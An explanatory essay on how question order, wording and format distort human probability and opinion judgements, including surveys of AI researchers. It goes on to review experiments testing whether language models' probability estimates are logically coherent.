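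The rule comes from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics. According to the news service Inside Science, Wang stresses that her team doesn't claim the brain is a quantum computer. The model represents a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. Once the person has answered, the arrow points in the direction of that answer, and the next question starts from there. In the simplest version, the arrow and all the directions lie in a plane, with an angle θ between "yes" to A and "yes" to B. Whatever someone answers first, the probability of giving the opposite answer next is sin²θ. The share of mixed answers is therefore sin²θ in both orders, regardless of people's initial opinions. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality also holds in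 spaces with more dimensions.

In 2014 Wang et al. tested the rule on 70 nationally representative surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments, and reported strong support for it. The rule failed in a Gallup poll that asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and told respondents about each man's gambling scandal just before the question about him. The share of mixed answers was 34% in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer had expected this failure because their derivation assumes that only the first answer changes the context of the second question. Inside Science reports that the rule also failed, as predicted, in a survey with a third question between the two.

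Support for the equality is not the same as support for the quantum model. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a much simpler habit satisfies it too. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability *r*, whatever the second question is, and otherwise answer the second question as if nobody had asked them the first. Only people who don't repeat can give mixed answers. If *a* and *b* are the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first, the share of mixed answers is

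(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*].

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly, even though the order affects the ratings. B's rating moves by *r*(*a* − *b*) when B comes second, and A's moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

But simple repetition doesn't describe people well. In the Clinton and Gore poll, *r* would have to be about 0.54 to produce the observed share of mixed answers. Both ratings would then have moved by about 12 points, but among the people in the table Clinton's rose by 5 and Gore's fell by 9. Repetition also always pulls two ratings together, but when Gallup asked about the honesty of the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole in 1995, their ratings moved further apart, and the equality still held. Kang notes that across the larger set of surveys, Wang et al. found almost no correlation (0.04) between the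 observed order effects and those a repetition model predicts.

The standard quantum model can explain order effects or stable answers, but it has trouble explaining both for the same pair of questions. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and a colleague (2014) point out that people usually repeat their answer when asked the same question again, even with another question in between. In the model, questions that show order effects disturb each other, so the question in between should make the repeated answer less certain. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a later review, still treats the equality as evidence for a quantum-like structure in human judgement. The equality is better supported as a description of survey answers than as evidence about how people produce them. Kang makes the same distinction when applying it to a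 language model.

### When the question is about a probability

Unlike the opinions collected in the surveys above, probabilities must follow the rules of probability theory, and a change of wording can lead people to break those rules. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), for example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it. Researchers call this error the conjunction fallacy.

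Following Schwarz's reasoning, one could object that readers who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half of the respondents still made the error. A split-ballot version avoids the objection because each respondent sees only one description. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. One group gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Another group gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. Adding the invasion made the story easier to believe, even though the two events together are less probable than the suspension alone.

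Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

In support theory, replacing a description with a list of its parts is called unpacking. It tends to increase the description's support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated an average chance of 58% that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes. Other students gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. The theory's formula makes the probabilities of A and B add up to 1 when they are the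 only two options, so a test that only compares a claim with its negation could miss this inconsistency.

The way a question divides the possible outcomes also affects the answer. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people's answers lean towards giving every listed option the same probability. Suppose a forecaster's evidence suggests a 10% chance of more than 5 mm of rain in Canberra, and the forecaster gives the evidence a weight of three quarters and an equal split a weight of one quarter. If the question lists two options (more than 5 mm, or not), the answer is ¾ × 0.10 + ¼ × 0.50 = 0.20. If it lists three (no rain, up to 5 mm, and more than 5 mm), the answer is about 0.16. Wording can have this effect even when the question doesn't list the options. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in *Partition Priming in Judgment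 Under Uncertainty* (2003) that asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week moves answers towards 1/2, while asking whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday moves them towards 1/7.

People also favor some numbers over others. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer 50% mean that they have no idea, not that the event will happen half the time. Other answers bunch at multiples of ten and five. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari use all of a person's answers to judge how coarsely that person rounds. If someone answers every question with 0, 50 or 100, Manski and Molinari treat a 50 as anything from 25 to 75. If someone's answers are all multiples of ten, a 50 probably means something between 45 and 55. Rounding can make coherent beliefs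 look incoherent. A person who thinks three outcomes are equally likely, and rounds each to 30%, gives probabilities that add up to 90%.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain much of this with random error. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), they suppose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and misread each case with probability *d*. If the true share is *P*, the average estimate is

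*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*.

This pulls every estimate towards 1/2. For a claim and its negation the pulls cancel, so the average estimates still add up to 1. With three exclusive outcomes they add up to 1 + *d*, and with ten to 1 + 8*d*. Support theory attributes this pattern to unpacking. The 15-point gap in the experiment on causes of death would require a *d* of 7.5%. The errors also cancel in the rule that the probabilities of two events add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does. Costello and Watts found that people's answers satisfied this rule on average while violating others, which is hard to explain if people ignore probability theory altogether.

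*The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), by Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, derives the same average from a different theory. In this theory, people imagine a few cases and adjust their answers because they don't fully trust such a small sample. Someone who imagines ten cases, finds that nine fit, and answers as if there had been one more case of each kind will say 10/12, or 83%, instead of 90%. The pull towards 1/2 is therefore a correction for limited information, whereas Costello and Watts's theory attributes it to error. Under both theories, averaging many answers removes the scatter but not the pull.

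The conjunction fallacy is the hardest result for the noise theory to explain. If the error rate *d* is the same for every question, a person may by chance rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, but the conjunction can't have the higher average rating. Costello and Watts therefore allow a somewhat higher error rate for conjunctions. This is plausible, since there is more to misread, but it makes the theory easier to fit to any result.

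### Asking AI researchers about the future of AI

Surveys of AI researchers show how much these effects can matter when nobody knows the right answer. The research group AI Impacts has asked researchers several times when AI will match or exceed human workers. One version of the question is about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what is feasible, not when employers will actually replace workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers responded to the first survey, and that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and of full automation of labor within 122 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the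 Future of AI* (2024) gives the years for three surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date given for all occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date given for all tasks. The surveys assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of researchers can't plausibly explain a gap of about 70 years or more in all three surveys. Part of the gap may come from context. Researchers who got the version about occupations first considered when machines could do particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about those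 jobs may have made full automation seem further off. The surveys can't separate this effect from that of the words "task" and "occupation", because the wording and the preceding questions changed together.

The researchers also answered in one of two formats, whose wording appears in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a related survey from 2019. The fixed-years version asked, "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years? 20 years? 50 years?" The fixed-probabilities version gave a probability, such as 10%, and asked in how many years HLMI would be that likely to exist. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing in 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about 10%. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows that the fixed-years version produced later forecasts. If a survey pools the two formats, its headline date depends partly on how many people answered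 each one.

Questions about human extinction add the problem of very small probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity and put some of the same questions to the public. Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The public's median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The institute then gave the same group eight or ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower than the first answers by factors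 of about 750,000 and 600,000.

The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The examples probably affected the answers. When the institute removed the rarest ones in a later survey, Karger says, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was as small as possible. In that case the number carries little information, because it depends on where the researcher ended the list. A percentage scale can instead push answers too high, since someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may choose a small whole number such as 2%.

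AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods defends the use of percentages. Someone who believes in a risk of 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many AI researchers also gave answers well above 10%, which can't all be tiny probabilities badly expressed. Those who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. These are good reasons to doubt that AI researchers' answers would fall as far as the public's, but they don't show how far the researchers' answers would fall. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or on superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

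By comparison, changes to the wording had little effect. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about AI advances in general, one about human inability to control AI systems, and one about the next 100 years. In 2023 the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust, and the medians do support the claim that the typical researcher gives at least 5%. But the question about losing control had the highest median, even though losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster. The forecasters in 1982 made the same kind of error about Poland. Rounding may exaggerate the difference here, because few people answer 7%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

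### What survey researchers do about it

The standard remedy for order effects is to randomise the order. This lets researchers measure the first question's influence on the second and keeps one order from deciding the result, but it doesn't remove the influence. If half the sample gets each order, Clinton's rating in the Gallup poll averages 53.5%. That average is useful for comparison with another poll that used the same design, but it still contains the order effect, because half the respondents had just been asked about Gore.

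Balanced wording counters people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Schuman and Presser found that about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another random group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. When asked to choose between the two, 46% chose individuals. The main advantage of offering a choice is that nobody can pick both answers, so majorities can't agree with two opposing claims. Schuman and Presser also found that adding "or oppose" to a question about whether people favour something made little difference, but adding an argument for the other side often changed the answers. The result then depends on how good the arguments in the question are.

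Cognitive interviews help researchers find misunderstandings before a survey. Researchers ask a few people to answer the questions while thinking aloud, then rewrite whatever confuses them. AI Impacts tested its questions this way, but respondents' forecasts still changed with the framing. A person who thinks aloud about one version can reveal that a word is unclear, but usually can't report how they would have answered another version.

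The remaining remedy is to ask a question in several forms and publish all the results. AI Impacts found in its early surveys that framing affected answers, and it has kept all the versions since. Repeating them also makes it possible to compare results over time. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier and their forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, so they had come to expect both sooner, although the two dates still differed. Where the true answer is known, researchers could also test which form produces more accurate answers. Karger describes experiments that ask in different ways for the chance of dying from causes such as lightning or a bee sting, and then compare the answers with death records. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, though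 he warned that this might not hold up.

Rewording a question changes its frame but cannot remove it. Rugg could have replaced "forbid" and "allow" with "ban" and "permit", but those words have connotations too. A question about rain has to list some number of outcomes, and that number suggests an equal share for each, such as 50% for two outcomes or 10% for ten. A percentage scale makes 1% look like a small answer, a request for "1 in X" makes 1 in 100 look like a large one, and removing the examples leaves people to supply their own. For a risk like extinction, no death records exist to show which format gives more accurate estimates, so anyone who quotes the public's estimate has to choose between 5% and 1 in 15 million or report both.

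## Experiments on whether AI systems' probabilities fit together

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr asked language models logically related questions and checked whether the answers were consistent. Paleka and colleagues later wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed even simple checks, such as negation, on one-sentence forecasting questions. More recent experiments have found some incoherence in almost every model, but the amount varies about a hundredfold between models, and irrelevant details in the prompt can raise it tenfold.

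### The first tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. One pair was rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair, they asked how likely each event was, how likely both were, how likely at least one was, and how likely each was without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that come to zero for any coherent forecaster, such as

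*P*(rainy) + *P*(cold) − *P*(both) − *P*(at least one)

and

*P*(rainy) + *P*(cold but not rainy) − *P*(at least one).

The first sum adds two probabilities and subtracts two, and it is zero on average when calculated from people's answers. The second sum adds one more probability than it subtracts, and sums like this are above zero when calculated from people's answers. Sums with two extra additions are about twice as far above zero. All four models showed the same pattern.

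Zhu and Griffiths explain this pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, the theory that people correct for having imagined only a few cases. If someone imagines ten cases, then adds one where the event happens and one where it doesn't, the second sum averages 1/12 (about 0.08), and a sum that adds two more probabilities than it subtracts averages 0.17. They acknowledge that Costello and Watts's noise theory predicts the same pattern. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce it, getting 0 for the first sum and 0.5 for the second. The pattern therefore shows that the models' answers lean towards 0.5, but not why. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, though neither reached it.

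To test whether coherence predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues applied their ten checks to forecasters built on eight models from 2024, using questions from prediction websites and news articles whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The conditional check, which requires the probability of P times that of Q given P to equal the probability of both, predicted accuracy best. Its correlation with the forecasters' Brier scores was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, possibly because a forecaster can pass it by answering 0.5 to every question, which fails the conditional check.

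OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, failed the negation check on 58% of the website questions. It also failed on 56% when the second question only reworded the first. Much of the apparent bad logic in this experiment could therefore be sensitivity to wording, and a different experiment would be needed to tell the two apart.

### Betting on stock returns

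Paleka and colleagues used language models to write the related questions and to reject faulty ones, so a few of the supposed negations may not have been exact. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem by asking about stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each. They gave the model a stock's last 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, but not the company's name. They then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. Four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, make 14 possible events, such as "below −1" and "anything except between 0 and 1". Each question was asked in a new session. Over all versions of the experiment, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

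They scored each set of answers by the profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. GPT-OSS-120B, which they used for most of their work, had the lowest average, 0.0021, although the profit reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding the answers to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994. Since the profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent answers, making this model's 14 answers for a typical stock coherent would mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

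The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because the score has little room to vary on such questions. Suppose that returns fall in the four ranges 12%, 38%, 38% and 12% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies scores about 0.195, and daily returns are so hard to predict that few forecasters could do much better. The score also squares errors, so an answer that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01. Coherence still separated the models more clearly after allowing for chance. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit and 32 in Brier score.

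Questions that link two stocks exposed more incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about combinations, such as stock A falling sharply while stock B rises slightly, the average guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. But extra questions can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about stock A's ranges and four about combinations. In a linked set, the four combinations divided one of stock A's ranges according to what stock B did, so their probabilities should have added up to that range's probability. In a dispersed set, each combination belonged to a different range, so no such sum applied. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks.

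The model answered each question in a separate session, without information about which set the question belonged to, so this result isn't evidence that the links made its answers worse. A linked set contains one more equation, which gives a bettor one more way to exploit the same kind of answers.

### The same questions after different prompts

Andrews and Sarkar then kept the 14 questions fixed and changed how they asked them. The table gives the effect on GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit.

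| Change from the basic prompt | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns in each range, start from those shares and then use judgement | much higher |
| Name the company | somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | lower |
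| Ask about two events together, neither of which includes the other | higher |
| Ask all 14 questions together | almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the user | higher for most remarks, up to about tenfold |

The effects in the first six rows were statistically significant. The first two seem contradictory, since both changes direct the model towards past frequencies. A possible explanation is that the first change gives the model the same counts in every session, while the second lets it do its own count each time and adjust the result. The headline's effect is harder to justify. Although news about a company can be a good reason to change a forecast, a forecaster who changes one of the 14 answers should change the others to match.

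Six of the seven irrelevant remarks raised incoherence significantly. The largest increases came from remarks that the user's gut put the probability at around 70% and that the user felt optimistic. The other four mentioned fear about the stock, a stake of 10% of the user's savings, a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee. A number in a remark could raise incoherence by pulling the model's answers towards it. If a model would normally give an event 0.40 and its complement 0.60, and a mention of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04. A bettor could then guarantee 0.02 per unit staked, about ten times the model's usual average. This can't explain the effect of the coffee remark, which contains no number.

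Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions together reduced the incoherence in its answers to about the level that rounding would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests models on political, economic and technological forecasts, treats coherence within one chat as a weaker property than coherence across separate chats. Averaging repeated answers to the same question helped little, because GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gives the same answer.

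### When the model has to infer a hidden fact

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether ordinary models obey the law of total probability without special training. The questions depended on something the model had to work out from evidence. The test is relevant to Scientist AI, a system proposed by the organisation LawZero that would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Scientist AI could answer a question directly, or it could consider several explanations of the evidence and average over them. The two methods agree only if its probabilities obey the law.

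One item concerns a fictional textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless sources in 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. A source with no track record reports that the plant won't close. The *Vigoum Gazette*, which got one of its three earlier reports right, also reports that it won't close. A third source, with five correct reports out of five, reports that it will.

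The model answers five questions in separate sessions. The first is how likely the plant is to close (the correct answer is 0.307). The next two are how likely the *Gazette* is to be careful (0.258) and careless (0.742). The last two are how likely the plant is to close if the *Gazette* is careful (0.114) and if it is careless (0.374).

To get the 0.114, start from odds of 3 to 7 that the plant will close. The source with no record is right 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.55 = 74.5% of the time, so its report multiplies the odds by 0.255/0.745. The report from a careful *Gazette* multiplies them by 0.15/0.85. The third source's record makes it very probably careful, and therefore right about 83% of the time, so its report multiplies the odds by 0.833/0.167. The result is odds of about 0.129 to 1, which is a probability of 0.114. The law of total probability then gives

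0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

which agrees with the direct answer.

Potash measures the gap between the direct answer and this sum in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. If a model gives a probability of 0.40 for the plant's closure but gets the other four answers right, the gap is 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

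A gap may be rewording noise, where the wording of a question happens to push one answer up or down, or persistent incoherence, where the gap remains under every wording. To tell these apart, Potash asked some items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose the three gaps for an item are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their variance is 0.04, so the rewording noise is √0.04 = 0.2. Their mean is 0.3, but the mean of three answers contains a third of the noise variance. Subtracting that third from the squared mean and taking the square root gives a persistent incoherence of √(0.3² − 0.04/3), about 0.28. If the gaps were 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the noise would be 0.3 and the estimate of persistent incoherence would be zero. Potash makes the same calculation with averages over 83 such comparisons.

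| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, percentage points | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
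| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap in log-odds, but the estimates suggest different causes. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging over several wordings should shrink them. Gemini's gaps stay away from zero, so asking again wouldn't shrink them. But the two models' intervals overlap considerably, and confirming this difference would take a larger sample. The estimate of zero for Claude Opus 5.5 is also uncertain, because its interval includes the estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol.

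For most models, the persistent gaps varied in direction from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. All seven models had gaps near zero on simple items that stated every number. The largest gaps came from claims made up of several linked facts, with the reliability of the sources described only in words such as "almost always correct". On these, the average gap was 0.80 for Claude Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. The verbal descriptions can't fully explain these gaps, because six of the seven models had gaps of 0.11 or less on items about diagnosing a faulty pump, which also used verbal descriptions.

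Longer reasoning did not go with better coherence. The two models with the smallest gaps wrote the least before answering, but they also differ from the others in developer and training. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of each item within each model. The correlations between reasoning length and gap size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, none distinguishable from zero. This comparison covers only small natural variations in length. Potash ran every model with some reasoning, so the results don't show what would happen without any.

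In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) apply the same law to estimates about populations. They split a population into two groups, then keep splitting each group. At every level, the average of the groups' estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population, should equal the estimate for the whole population.

### Ten questions about three labels

Li and colleagues compared Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In one group of items, for example, a hypothesis followed from a premise, contradicted it or did neither. Li and colleagues asked three questions about each label X: whether X applied, whether X did not apply, and whether one of the other two, Y or Z, applied. In a tenth question, they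 asked which label applied. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both by reading the probability it assigned to the token "yes" and by asking it to write a probability.

The probabilities of a label and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities, and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues read the token probabilities. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both the label and its negation.

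Exactly one label applies to each item, so coherent answers to "Is it X?" must average 1/3 over the three labels, whichever label is correct. The other two forms must average 2/3. Comparing the actual averages with these values shows which form of question causes the incoherence.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, written probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
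| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev gives too much probability to single labels. Its answers for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1. Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels add up to 0.71, while its written probabilities are close to correct for single labels and too high for negations. The size and direction of a model's incoherence therefore depend on whether a researcher uses its token probabilities or its written ones.

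Answers near 0 or 1 leave little room for incoherence, so Li and colleagues looked separately at the pairs where Jev and Qwen's token probabilities roughly agreed about the label. Jev missed by 0.028 on these pairs and Qwen by 0.257, so confidence doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also sent every question to Jev twice. The answers differed slightly, but in a coherent model that variation would produce an average miss of about 0.013, a fifth of what they found.

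They did not control for rewording. "Not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the sum of its answers for a label and its negation differed from 1. Some of Jev's incoherence may therefore be what Potash calls rewording noise, and asking each question in several wordings would show how much.

Jev's answers and the probabilities that Qwen wrote also differ in a way the average doesn't show. About 70% of Qwen's written answers were 0.05 or 0.95, so its pairs often added up to exactly 1. The sum was off by more than 0.1 in 12% of Qwen's pairs and 19% of Jev's, but some of Qwen's errors were very large.

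Jev's average miss stayed at 0.064 when all ten questions were in one request, whereas GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when given its questions together. Jev may process each question in a request without using the others, but its developer hasn't published how it works.

### Human errors and machine errors

Zhu and Griffiths found a human pattern in older models, but later results are more mixed. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used questions that other researchers had asked Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered in the role of each of 553 participants, described by age, gender, education and region. Some participants had rated two events together as more likely than either one alone, and some had given complementary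 events probabilities that didn't add up to 1. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination above the less likely event but never above both, and its probabilities for complementary events added up to almost exactly 1.

Imannezhad and colleagues point out that early quantum models of judgement predict this pattern, because they allow the first error and forbid the second. But any small error would have a similar effect. The correct probability of a combination is no higher than that of its less likely part, so a slight overestimate can exceed that part, while exceeding both parts usually takes a much larger one. The task may also have been easy for GPT-5. OpenAI released the model almost five years after the election, so it may have been trained on the results in each state and answered close to 0 or 1.

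Jev's answers partly fit two theories of human judgement. Support theory correctly predicts that separate answers for three exclusive labels will add up to more than 1, but it wrongly predicts that "Y or Z" will be rated more likely than the vaguer "not X". Costello and Watts's noise theory, with an error rate of 13.5%, predicts averages of 0.378 for "Is it X?" and 0.622 for "Is it Y or Z?", close to Jev's 0.380 and 0.624. But it also predicts 0.622 for "Is it not X?", where Jev averaged 0.674. Qwen's token probabilities fit neither theory.

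Potash's results also vary by model. The claims made up of several facts are conjunctions, so a model that committed the conjunction fallacy would give direct answers that are too high compared with its other answers. Claude Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tend to be too high in this sense, while Gemini's tend to be too low.

Models also reproduce only part of the disagreement among people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) collected judgements from 25 to 30 people on each of 210 uncertain inferences and found graded and varied answers. None of the eight reasoning models it tested consistently matched the spread of human answers. Psychology has supplied good tests for language models, but it hasn't reliably predicted the direction of their errors.

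### Are stronger models more coherent?

Within a family of models, the larger ones usually give probabilities that fit together better. Zhu and Griffiths found this in both families they tested, and in Potash's test the small Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse than Claude Opus 5.5. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues used separate conversations to measure models' odds before the evidence, their odds after it and the strength of the evidence. They then compared the change in odds with what Bayes' theorem requires, and found that agreement increased with model size.

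The relation is much looser between families. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models that bet on stock returns, ahead of newer and generally stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for detailed study because it looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data, so its lead is unlikely to be a fluke of these 100 stock-days. However, they used each provider's default reasoning settings, and different settings might change the order.

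Whether a model's probabilities fit together also depends on the rule being tested. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the conjunction rule and on whether their probabilities keep moving in the right direction as a quantity in the question increases. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the conjunction rule, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time. On the second test, both models' probabilities moved in the wrong direction about 29% of the time. Models' training data probably includes many explanations of the famous conjunction fallacy, so passing that test may be weak evidence that a model's other probabilities are coherent.

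### Incoherence as a warning of inaccuracy

Models with more coherent answers tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91. Part of this relationship is mathematically necessary, because moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance, whatever the outcomes. For Mistral Small 3.2, that distance was at least 0.2 on average, so incoherence alone added at least 0.04 to its total squared error for 14 questions. This added about 0.003 to its Brier score, while the 15 models' scores span only 0.019. For GPT-OSS-120B, the minimum increase is negligible.

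General ability probably explains much of the rest, because a better model is likely to be both more coherent and better at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues checked this by comparing their forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on a general-knowledge exam. The correlations were 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. With all ten coherence checks combined, using the logarithmic measure, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Coherence was a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than the exam, but they tested too few forecasters to be sure.

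Comparing answers from the same model removes the effect of general ability. Potash found that a model's direct answers were less accurate on items with larger gaps, with rank correlations between gap and error of 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times the error on items with gaps of 0.1 or less. Part of this relation is again arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. If the direct answer and the sum had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37, so arithmetic could account for much of the link, though probably not all of it.

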